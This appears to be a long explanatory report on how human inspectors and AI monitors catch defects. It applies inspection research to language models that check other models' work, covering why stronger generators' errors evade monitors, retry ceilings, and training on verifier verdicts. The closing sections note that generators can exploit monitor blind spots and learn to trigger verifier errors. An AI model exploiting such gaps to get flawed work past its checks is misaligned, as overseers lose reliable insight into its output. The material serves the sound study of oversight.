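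Using inspectors' confidence to choose parts for a second inspection was neither effective nor efficient, although See's preliminary observations had suggested that it might help. This may be because an inspector who never noticed a defect has little reason to doubt the verdict, so the part isn't inspected again. The preliminary results also showed accuracy ranging from about 10% for some types of defect to 90% for others, so an overall catch rate depends heavily on which defects the experimenter puts in the test.

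### Failures of search and failures of decision

An inspector can miss a defect by never noticing it, or by noticing it and judging it acceptable. The US Federal Aviation Administration separated these failures by filming twelve airline inspectors as they examined metal panels with artificial cracks around the rivets. According to the FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), a pause to look at a rivet from another angle showed that something had caught the inspector's attention. If an inspector moved past a cracked rivet without pausing, the researchers counted the miss as a failure of search. The results for four of the inspectors show how much people can differ in why they miss defects.

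| Inspector | Cracked rivets noticed | Share of those reported | Cracked rivets reported overall | Good rivets wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 73% | 51% | 2% |
| 2 | 49% | 44% | 20% | 1% |
| 6 | 60% | 100% | 60% | 5% |
| 7 | 53% | 100% | 53% | 0% |

Inspectors 1 and 7 had almost the same catch rate, but Inspector 1 noticed more cracks and then dismissed a quarter of them. The eleven inspectors with usable recordings located only 44% to 69% of the cracked rivets while searching. Many of the cracks were shorter than airlines expect inspectors to find, so these figures do not measure how often inspectors miss dangerous cracks.

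Failures of search limit the catch rate, and changing the threshold cannot remove that limit. Inspector 6 reported everything that attracted attention, whether or not it was a crack, and still missed 40% of the cracked rivets. The simple bell-curve model has no such limit, because it assumes the inspector has looked at the evidence and only has to decide how suspicious it is.

### Rare defects

People miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare. *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) reviews an experiment by Harris (1968) in which four groups of inspectors worked at different defect rates, and the groups with lower rates caught a smaller share of the defects. Baker and Schuck later reanalysed the data, found no significant difference in sensitivity between the groups, and concluded that Harris was wrong to say accuracy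 had declined. Embrey points out that Harris had used a different measure. The inspectors could distinguish defects equally well at every rate, but they demanded stronger evidence when defects were rarer. Harris's measure, the share of defects caught, is the relevant one for a buyer who receives the missed defects.

Later experiments on visual search found the same effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes one by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* found that making targets rare reduced sensitivity somewhat but shifted the threshold much more.

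Expert inspectors also show the effect in ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during routine screening than in that session. A test in which half the items are defective can therefore overstate the catch rate in real use.

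*An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973) examined ten months of inspectors' records at a glass factory, which suggested that the inspectors were trying to keep the outgoing defect rate constant. If they fully succeeded, improving production would not reduce the defect rate customers saw. For instance, if the incoming defect rate fell from 2% to 1% while the outgoing rate stayed at 0.2%, the miss rate would rise from about 10% to 20%. However, giving the inspectors faster feedback on their performance halved the share of faults they missed.

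Most attempts to eliminate the effect of rarity have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues scattered 50 extra targets, each followed by feedback, among 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which had a target. Their participants found more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms. But when people had to look for two letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the extra targets. Seeding familiar defects may therefore do little to help an inspector notice unfamiliar ones.

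### Complexity, pace and time on task

Inspectors also find a smaller share of the defects in complicated products. Harris (1966) had experienced judges rate the complexity of ten pieces of electronic equipment and found a strong negative correlation between complexity and defect detection. *Task complexity in visual inspection* (1986) tested 18 industrial quality-control staff and 48 students to separate some of the possible causes. Increasing the number of possible fault types from two to six mainly affected search, while applying a different standard to each type mainly affected decisions. The professionals' performance did not differ significantly from the students'.

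Embrey explains that inspectors with more time per item reject more of the defective items but also more of the good ones. Drury's *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) compared seven studies and found similar results whatever the product. Inspectors working at high speed notice few suspicious features of any kind, so they miss many defects but raise few false alarms. With enough time, their accuracy is limited less by search than by their ability to judge what they have found.

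The effect of long sessions is less clear. People in laboratory experiments often detect fewer signals as a session goes on, but Embrey cites researchers who maintained that nobody had demonstrated this decline in industry. Belt (1971) gave the same people a laboratory watching task and a realistic simulation of factory inspection. Their performance declined on the laboratory task but held steady on the simulation, which they seemed to find more motivating. Even so, See and colleagues repeat a recommendation to limit continuous visual inspection to two hours.

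### Second inspections

A second inspector who checks the passed items should catch some of the defects the first one missed, but has a harder job because the first has already removed many of them. If the second inspector becomes more lenient because defects are rarer, they will catch a smaller share of the defects in front of them than the first inspector did. The remaining defects may also be harder to see, as the theory of shared errors predicts.

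Embrey describes a case of this kind that Belbin (1957) reported in the inspection of ball bearings. The first inspection found 63% of the defects. The second found another 16%, which was 43% of those the first had missed. Together they caught 79%, whereas two independent inspections that each caught 63% would have caught 86%. These figures don't show whether the second inspection caught a smaller share because the threshold shifted or because the remaining defects were harder to find, and Belbin did not say whether the second inspection was independent.

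Drury, Karwan and Vanderwarker started from this falling detection rate in *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986). They used signal detection theory to model each inspector as a cautious observer, who adjusts to the costs of errors but less than would be ideal. A computer program chose the best rewards and penalties for each inspector, and the researchers compared ways of combining the two inspectors. As expected, two inspectors did better than one. The method of combining them changed the system's performance by only 5% to 10%, and the inspectors' degree of caution mattered even less.

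This seems to conflict with the fashion-house example, where the choice between majority and unanimity mattered a lot. The results probably differ because the five inspectors in that example had fixed error rates, while Drury and colleagues could adjust their inspectors' incentives. If either inspector's objection is enough to reject an item, each can be made more lenient to keep false alarms from accumulating. The choice of rule will probably matter more when a developer combines two monitors without resetting their thresholds. The study also compared model inspectors, so it doesn't show how closely real people would respond to such incentives.

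Experiments with real inspectors suggest that a second opinion helps most when defects are easy to see. Schlegel and colleagues (1973) found that two people inspecting simple shapes on a conveyor caught about as many defects as expected if their errors were independent. Embrey notes that the shapes were considerably easier to inspect than most industrial items. *Errors in visual search* offers an explanation. It found that people missed clearly visible targets almost at random but were more likely to miss the same faint targets repeatedly. Harris and Chaney had ten people independently inspect an electronic module. Adding inspectors beyond the sixth improved detection of minor defects but not critical ones.

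### Which effects apply to machines

Like human inspectors, machine monitors miss defects and raise false alarms, and a single catch rate can hide how much their performance varies between types of defect. Monitors can also miss a defect because they never look where it is, much as human inspectors do. If a monitor approves a command without opening the script that the command runs, lowering its threshold for suspicion won't reveal what is in the script.

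When defects are rare, any monitor's flags are less trustworthy, but a machine's threshold for flagging need not shift as a person's does. A language model that judges each output in a fresh session has no memory of the thousands of harmless outputs before it. It could still become too lenient if its instructions described defects as rare, if its training examples contained few of them, or if it read many outputs in one session. Seeded defects can keep people alert and measure their accuracy, but they wouldn't make a monitor without memory more alert.

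Human miss rates may not apply directly to software, because fatigue and boredom may affect only the human inspectors. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. Unclear instructions are a problem for both humans and software. Embrey describes a group of fabric inspectors, some of whom rejected 53% of the product and others 13%, because nobody had told some of them that the specification allowed a tolerance of 3 millimetres.

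### Seeded defects and natural ones

A seeded test measures how well inspectors find the defects that its designers thought to include, and the results can transfer poorly to real defects. In the FAA study, the same twelve inspectors also examined a real Boeing 737 with natural cracks and other flaws. Inspector 9 found the most cracks in the artificial panels, 77 of 117, but the fewest flaws on the aircraft, 10 of 64. Inspector 2 found the fewest cracks in the panels, 22, but tied for the most flaws on the aircraft, with 34. The researchers thought the artificial cracks probably didn't look the way Inspector 2 expected cracks to look.

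Crack length predicted detection well on the panels, where the inspectors as a group had a 50% chance of finding a crack 0.13 inches long. On the aircraft, the estimated length for a 50% chance was 4.5 inches, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 72 inches. The aircraft cracks were in many kinds of structure, and length explained very little about which ones the inspectors found.

Miss rates are harder to measure with natural defects because nobody has a complete list of them. On average, the inspectors found about 41% of the listed flaws in the areas of the aircraft they examined. But 49 of the 64 listed flaws were cracks known only because at least one inspector had found them, so the true catch rate was probably lower.

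Some misses also reflect a decision about what is worth reporting rather than a failure to see the defect. All twelve inspectors reported a crack that had severed a frame, but only three reported another clearly visible crack about five inches away. One inspector stopped looking there because the whole frame would need repair anyway.

The most serious gap is defects that neither the inspectors nor the test designers expect. At the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan, a crack in a tube grew for 12 years while analysts repeatedly overlooked it in ultrasonic recordings. Sanquist and Harrison report that the analysts' training had focused on flaws on the outside of the tube, and that they had discounted the possibility of cracks on the inside. The analysts also compared each recording with only the one before it, which hid the crack's gradual growth. They could have scored perfectly on a test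 seeded only with outside flaws.

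## Experiments with models that check other models' work

AI models make plenty of mistakes of their own, so experiments on them don't need seeded defects. If the problems have known answers, the experimenter can tell which outputs are wrong and count how many of them a second model flags.

### The same monitor on weaker and stronger generators

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, each as both a generator and a monitor. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 on academic knowledge and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language. Each generator attempted every problem 64 times. The monitor read a problem and one worked solution, without the correct answer, then wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

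Strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, so a simple comparison of catch rates would have confused the effect of the generator with the effect of the problem's difficulty. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared generators only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, using one wrong solution from each generator.

Catch rates fell substantially as the generators got stronger, in all three subject areas and for nearly every monitor. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B and is no cheaper to run, but it is less capable. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, it answered correctly about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for Qwen3-32B.

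False alarms became rarer at the same time. Most monitors passed more than 70% of correct solutions, and that share approached 100% for the strongest generators.

A fall in the monitor's catch rate can cancel out a large improvement in the generator. Suppose a developer replaces a generator that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 4% of the time, and the catch rate falls from 68% to 17%. Undetected errors rise slightly, from 3.2% to 3.3% of all outputs. The monitor now catches 0.7 errors per 100 outputs instead of 6.8, so it prevents about a tenth as much harm for the same running cost.

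### Why stronger models' errors are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the kind of mistakes strong models make. Weak models often contradict themselves. In one problem, the task was to find the chance that two numbers, each picked from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B caught the error. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so no written step looks wrong.

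In a larger test of this explanation, GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. These surface errors were less common in wrong solutions from stronger generators. This evidence is correlational and relies on another model's judgement, but it fits the theory of deceptive defects described earlier. A better generator eliminates the obvious defects first, so a larger share of the remaining ones are hard to see.

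Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the fall. If a benchmark's official answer is wrong, a correct solution counts as an error, and a monitor that approves it appears to have missed an error. Such cases make up a larger share of a strong generator's apparent errors because it makes fewer real ones. If 1% of the official answers were wrong, they could account for a quarter of the apparent errors of a generator that seemed to fail 4% of the time, but only a tenth for one that seemed to fail 10%.

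### Hard problems mainly cause false alarms

Problem difficulty affected the monitors differently from generator strength. Zhou and colleagues rated each problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. Monitors rejected correct solutions more often on harder problems, but the share of incorrect solutions they caught showed no consistent trend.

The monitors' written reasoning suggests this happened because they often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. A monitor that got the problem wrong would then reject a correct solution. In one problem, two people have matching bags of five differently coloured balls. One moves a random ball to the other's bag, the other moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match again. The generator correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution. On the hardest problems, GPT-4o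 made this kind of mistake in its own working in 39.1% of its false alarms.

A monitor that checks solutions against its own answer can do worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a question has three options and the monitor picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct solution and accepts any wrong solution with the same answer as its own. If wrong solutions are split evenly between the two wrong options, the monitor correctly judges half of the wrong solutions and none of the correct ones. Zhou and colleagues found accuracy below chance on hard reasoning problems.

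In other settings, easy tasks can make a monitor too lenient. Iyengar found that a language model scoring attempted repairs to real software gave higher scores on issues that the repairing agent solved more often. Some of the model's apparent skill came from recognizing easy issues. Given a good and a bad repair from anywhere in the collection, it scored the good one higher 79% of the time, compared with 75% when both repairs were for the same issue.

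### When a better monitor helps

Averaged over all problems, models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking solutions. The correlation was strongest, above 0.9, on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, checking accuracy levelled off at about 65%, giving equal weight to correct and wrong solutions. Qwen3-32B solved the difficult problems 60% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 40%, but the two were about equally good as monitors. A monitor that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle mistake in another model's solution. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, but their accuracy as monitors differed by about 10 percentage points.

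Replacing a small monitor with GPT-4o helped least where errors were hardest to detect. Zhou and colleagues measured how much GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B each raised the share of correct answers among those it passed. The difference between them narrowed for strong generators and on the hardest problems, because neither monitor helped much. With strong generators, checking raised that share by at most about 10 percentage points. On the reasoning problems, each monitor caught fewer than half of the strongest generator's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o.

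A developer may get more from a monitor by pairing it with a weaker generator. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. In another test on the same problems, GPT-4o was right 95.2% of the time when it answered directly, using about 480 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per problem. When it checked Qwen3-4B's answers instead, it used 193 tokens per problem, and 95.4% of the answers it passed were right. But Qwen3-4B was already right 93.8% of the time without any check, so GPT-4o had few errors to catch.

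The models in this study are now old, so 68% and 17% shouldn't be taken as estimates for current monitors. But in further tests, catch rates still fell with stronger generators when the monitor was Qwen3-235B or either of two models that reason at length before answering, and when Zhou and colleagues used two quite different sets of instructions. All of these monitors worked from text alone. One that could run code or look things up might catch errors that they could not.

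### Fixed tests and thresholds that no longer fit

Iyengar found a similar effect in code, where the monitor was a fixed set of tests instead of a model. GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original HumanEval tests far more often than Vicuna-7B's did (see the section on several checks). Across all 17 models tested, more skilled models had wrong programs that passed more often, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, another set of programming problems, and the public tests for a set of competition problems showed the same ordering. These results replicate a 2024 finding by Stroebl and colleagues. They also support the conclusion of Zhou and colleagues with a different kind of evidence, because tests don't read the code and a coherent explanation can't affect their results.

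Iyengar found that monitors that give scores can pass more of a stronger model's wrong answers because the passing threshold isn't adjusted for that model. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which rate an answer's quality with a number, on solutions to the MATH-500 problems by Llama-3.1-8B and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B. With one threshold for both generators, 16 of the 19 reward models passed more of the stronger generator's wrong answers than of the weaker one's. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, only 9 of the 19 passed more of the stronger generator's wrong answers, about what chance would produce.

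The stronger generator's answers received higher scores whether they were right or wrong, so a threshold chosen for the weaker generator was too lenient for the stronger one. In signal detection terms, the effective strictness changed while the reward models' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same. The result comes from two generators in one family on one benchmark, and the count of 19 reflects only the direction of each difference, not its size.

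The monitors in the main experiment may also have become too lenient, since they missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms as the generators got stronger. How much of the lost catch rate a stricter threshold could recover depends on how far the false-alarm rate fell. If Qwen2.5-72B had flagged 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct solutions, catching 68% of the errors would correspond to a sensitivity of 1.75 in the bell-curve model. The table shows what would then happen if the developer made the monitor stricter with Qwen3-32B's solutions until it again flagged 10% of the correct ones.

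| False-alarm rate on Qwen3-32B before resetting | Sensitivity on Qwen3-32B | Catch rate before resetting | Catch rate after resetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 17% | 17% |
| 5% | 0.69 | 17% | 28% |
| 2% | 1.10 | 17% | 43% |
| 0.35% | 1.75 | 17% | 68% |

Resetting the threshold recovers the whole loss in the bottom row, where the monitor can distinguish right from wrong as well as before, but none of it in the top row, where the monitor has lost most of that ability. It is unclear from the published averages which row is closest, partly because Zhou and colleagues measured catch rates and false alarms on different selections of problems. Their monitors also gave a verdict without a score, so a developer would have to make them stricter by changing the instructions.

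Resetting a threshold this way requires only correct outputs from the new generator, which are usually plentiful. With 100 of them, the developer can aim for a false-alarm rate of 10% and expect the true rate to be between about 5% and 17%. To measure how many errors the monitor now catches, the developer also needs a sample of the new generator's errors, which are rarer and harder to identify. A fixed set of pass-or-fail tests has no threshold to reset, so the only remedy is to write better tests.

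A threshold is also useless if the monitor's scores hardly vary. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, had small models grade 2,100 points in students' explanations of mathematics and state their confidence in each verdict. A cascade then passed the less confident verdicts to a larger model. Alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had similar accuracy, at 91.7% and 89.5%. Haiku was more confident in a correct verdict than in an incorrect one about 86% of the time, and its cascade with Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human graders almost as well as Opus did alone, at 76% lower cost. Flash-Lite used only three confidence values and was nearly always close to certain, and no threshold brought its cascade up to the larger model's accuracy. The study did not test monitors on the work of stronger models, since the graded work came from students, but it shows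 that two cheap monitors with similar accuracy can differ greatly in their usefulness as the first stage of a cascade.

### Models checking their own errors

One inexpensive option is to have the generator check its own work, which makes the monitor as capable as the model it inspects. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found that the result depends heavily on how the developer presents the work. Tsui planted errors in answers to problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics, then showed each error to 14 open models in two otherwise identical versions. One version put the error in the user's message, and the other put it in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continued.

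The models often corrected an error in the user's message but did not correct the same error in their own answer. Tsui measures this "blind spot" as the proportional drop in how often a model reaches the right answer. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, so the problem was not limited to open models.

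The models could correct many of these errors, because they did so when the errors appeared to be someone else's. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to the example conversations used to train ordinary chat models, which contain almost no corrections. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. The models in the main test did not reason at length before answering. Newer models may have a smaller blind spot, because data written by models that reason at length are full of corrections.

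A developer can avoid much of this problem by presenting the output to a fresh session as someone else's work. But the results were much worse for natural errors than for planted ones. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes and attributed them to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. These errors were probably harder than the planted ones, because the models had already failed to correct them once, but they are also the errors that a monitor built from the same model would face.

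### When checking is much easier than producing

The results so far come mostly from monitors that read a solution and judge it, but some kinds of work allow a much better check. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. In some optimization problems, the solver can supply a certificate, a second set of numbers that proves no better solution exists. The monitor only needs to check the certificate, however hard the solution was to find. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, the monitors often had to solve the problem again, so they had little advantage over the generator.

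Formal proof is the strongest case for a cheap monitor. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, the author states a theorem formally and writes the proof in enough detail for a program to check every step. The program tests only whether each step follows from the rules and from established results, which doesn't require understanding the idea behind the proof or being able to find one. A more capable prover therefore can't get an invalid step accepted by making it more persuasive.

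The checker can therefore be far less capable than the prover and still be reliable. For example, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted the announcement of a Lean proof obtained with Anthropic's Claude. A proof checker could not have discovered the argument, but it could check every step without any mathematical insight.

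However, the checker doesn't test whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. The zeta function is usually introduced as an infinite sum that has a finite value only in part of the plane, where the function has no zeros. If someone defined it only in that region, the formal statement "every zero lies on the line" would be true only because there were no zeros. The checker would accept a valid proof of this, even though it wasn't the intended theorem. Someone therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. For a famous problem, many people can check the same few lines.

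Checking is much more work when nobody has a short, precise statement of what they want. A developer could have a program proved correct against a formal specification, but the specification for a complicated program might be long and contain mistakes. For a request such as "tidy up this project without breaking anything", much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as breaking something. Ordinary tests avoid some of this work by specifying the right behaviour only for a few inputs their author chose, whereas a proof covers every case in its statement. This is why GPT-4o's wrong programs could pass fixed tests, even though running a test is as mechanical as checking a proof.

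### Combining weak monitors

Where there is no such check, a developer can try to build a better monitor from several weak ones. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), Saad-Falcon and colleagues use a method called Weaver to combine the outputs of many imperfect monitors into a single score, with the aim of approaching a strong monitor's performance. Iyengar's experiments use judges' verdicts and reward-model scores from the data that Saad-Falcon and colleagues released.

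Iyengar used these data to select one answer from 4 to 64 attempts at each problem. On MATH-500, the attempt with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when the judges' verdicts decided the choice. On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, Weaver's combined score did worse than a single call to a judge, with the selected attempt right only about 43% of the time compared with 46% to 49%.

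Selecting the best of several attempts is also easier than monitoring. The selector succeeds if a correct attempt gets the highest score, even if many wrong attempts score nearly as well. A monitor has to decide whether to pass each output, including when every attempt is wrong. The 93% figure is therefore not a catch rate, and a monitor based on the same scores could still pass many errors.

### Judging work without a firm check

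Some outputs have neither a formal check nor an agreed correct answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

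Even the researchers often disagreed. Before the discussions, a second researcher agreed with the first one's preference 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences held with strong confidence after discussion, and to an estimated 77% for the pairs in the final benchmark. The 77% estimate compares scores that could come from two different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full.

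Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time. The other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at carrying out long tasks, so being good at those tasks evidently did not make a model good at this kind of judgement. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is too large to rank the models reliably, but the gap between most of them and the researchers is too large to be chance.

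The monitors failed even though two of them, Opus 5 and Fable 5, were newer and more capable than Opus 4.6, which had written the proposals. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but no other model improved consistently with more reasoning. Even the strongest available monitor would therefore have been unreliable.

Baig and colleagues found two weaknesses. Swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. This error appeared in 42% of their explanations when both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them. Both weaknesses suggest improvements, such as judging each pair in both orders,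 but the 60% figure already averages over the two orders and over versions with and without the question.

Disagreement between researchers also limits what such a benchmark can measure. Suppose every pair has a better proposal, and researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. If two of them agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time, and a perfect judge would appear to be wrong on 13% of the pairs. Fable 5's 60% agreement would mean it was right about 64% of the time. If the researchers tended to make the same mistakes, their agreement would overstate their accuracy, and a model that was right where they were wrong would be marked wrong.

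## Studies of models selected or trained on a monitor's verdicts

Developers often use a monitor's verdicts to decide when the generator should try again, or to train it to produce more outputs like the ones that passed. Both practices favour the defects that the monitor misses. Retrying stops as soon as a defective output passes, and training on the verdicts rewards the generator for defects of that kind. Factory inspection doesn't have this effect, because rejecting one part doesn't make the next more likely to get past the inspector.

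### The ceiling on retrying

Let q be the share of the generator's outputs that are correct, or 1 − p. If the developer discards each flagged output and tries again, every try has the same odds as the last. The probability that an accepted output is correct is therefore 1 minus the outgoing defect rate from the first section, or

q(1 − f) / (q(1 − f) + (1 − q)m)

The number of tries does not appear in the formula. If q is 0.5, f is 0.05 and m is 0.3, each try has a 47.5% chance of yielding a correct output that passes and a 15% chance of yielding a defective one that also passes, so 76% of accepted outputs are correct. Further tries make the loop more likely to end with an accepted output, but they can't raise that 76%.

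The formula assumes that every task is equally hard. If tasks differ in difficulty, retrying makes the accepted outputs worse. The table compares 100 equally hard tasks with a mixture in which the generator is right 95% of the time on half the tasks and 5% of the time on the others. The generator's average accuracy is 50% in both cases.

| Tries allowed | Equal tasks: correct and defective outputs accepted | Share correct | Mixed tasks: correct and defective outputs accepted | Share correct |
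|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 and 15 | 76% | 47.5 and 15 | 76% |
| 2 | 65 and 21 | 76% | 53 and 25 | 68% |
| 5 | 75 and 24 | 76% | 55 and 38 | 59% |
| Unlimited | 76 and 24 | 76% | 56 and 44 | 56% |

When easy and hard tasks are mixed, going from one try to five adds 8 correct outputs and 23 defective ones. Most of the easy tasks have an accepted output after the first try, so the later tries are mainly on hard tasks, where six in seven accepted outputs are defective.

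Retrying also lets the monitor be stricter, because a false alarm leads only to another try. In the bell-curve model, the same monitor would miss only 5% of defects if it were set to flag 30% of good outputs. If all tasks were equally hard, this would raise the ceiling from 76% to 93% and the average number of tries from 1.6 to 2.7. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the accuracy of such methods on a given problem depends exactly on the shape of the monitor's ROC curve.

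### Unit tests as the monitor

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) established this limit for unit tests, which check a program on a few chosen inputs. They studied whether a weak model could match a strong one by rewriting its program until it passed the tests. The monitor was the original tests for HumanEval and MBPP, and the ground truth was much larger sets of hidden tests. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

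Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong if a weaker model had written them. For several models, even unlimited retries could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The defective programs that passed also followed the requested naming and layout rules less closely than the correct ones, so retrying until a program passed selected for faults that the tests didn't measure.

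This is compatible with the earlier finding that stronger models' wrong programs pass fixed tests more often, because a weak model writes so many more wrong programs that they can still make up a larger share of those that pass. Suppose Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 87%. At the miss rates quoted earlier (1.5% for Vicuna and 31% for GPT-4o), about 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 4% of GPT-4o's.

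Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted between 0 and 8 for each defective program that passed. When this penalty was above zero, the best number of tries was often below 10, even if generating programs was free. For weak models it could be zero, meaning the developer would do better not to use the model.

The ceiling applies to a particular monitor, so a better one can raise it. A proof checker that never passes an invalid proof imposes no ceiling on the validity of proofs, and the developer can keep retrying until the budget runs out. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate many answers and verify them itself. Its performance kept improving as they scaled up this process, and eventually passed that of OpenAI's o1-Preview. But *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*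 found that search guided by a scoring model lost its advantage as the number of samples grew, and eventually did worse than plain repeated sampling. The scoring models had ranked some valid solutions too low.

### Dividing a budget between generating and checking

Iyengar measured how far checking can lag behind generation. Given enough tries, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 98% of 128 mathematics problems, but the accuracy of a majority vote among its answers levelled off near 43%. The problems also varied greatly in difficulty. The model was right 27% of the time on average, so if the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have included a correct answer 96% of the time. They did so only 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

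Iyengar's method, SPLIT, chooses how to divide a fixed budget. The developer first collects a pilot set, typically 8 to 64 attempts at each sampled task, and records whether each attempt is correct and the monitor's verdict on it. SPLIT uses these records to estimate how difficulty and the monitor's errors vary between tasks. It then predicts the success rate of every combination of generators, attempts and checks that fits the budget, and picks the best. On new tasks, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

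The best split between generating answers and judging them varied widely. On MATH-500, where extra judges tended to repeat the same mistakes, using one judge call per answer and the rest of the budget to generate answers was nearly optimal. The same rule lost 2.6 points on GPQA. Nine judge calls per answer was never the best choice on either benchmark. Choosing the split as if the judges' errors were independent raised the loss on GPQA from 0.11 to 0.53 points.

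When an agent repairing real software had only one attempt per issue, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 cut Iyengar's measure, the share of issues resolved, from 32.5% to 25.1%. The monitor discarded some correct patches, and the agent could not try again. SPLIT used no monitor for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Iyengar's measure treats a wrong patch and no patch as equally bad. A developer who would rather have no patch than a harmful one might still want the filter, and would need to weight the two outcomes differently before deciding whether to use it.

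### Verdicts as a training signal

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, an automatic verifier rewards those it accepts, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The verifier does the monitor's job. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, a correct answer earns 1 − f on average and a wrong one earns m. The difference between them,

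J = 1 − f − m

is the strength of the signal. For the monitor in the running example it is 0.75. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the size of J often matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors.

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, so the model can't learn to cause such errors. They mostly slow learning as long as J is positive. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A retry loop using those verdicts could have ended with a correct answer on at most 60% of questions, because it would have accepted only wrong answers on the rest. A trained model can be more accurate than the verdicts used to train it because what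 it learns from the correctly rewarded questions carries over to the others.

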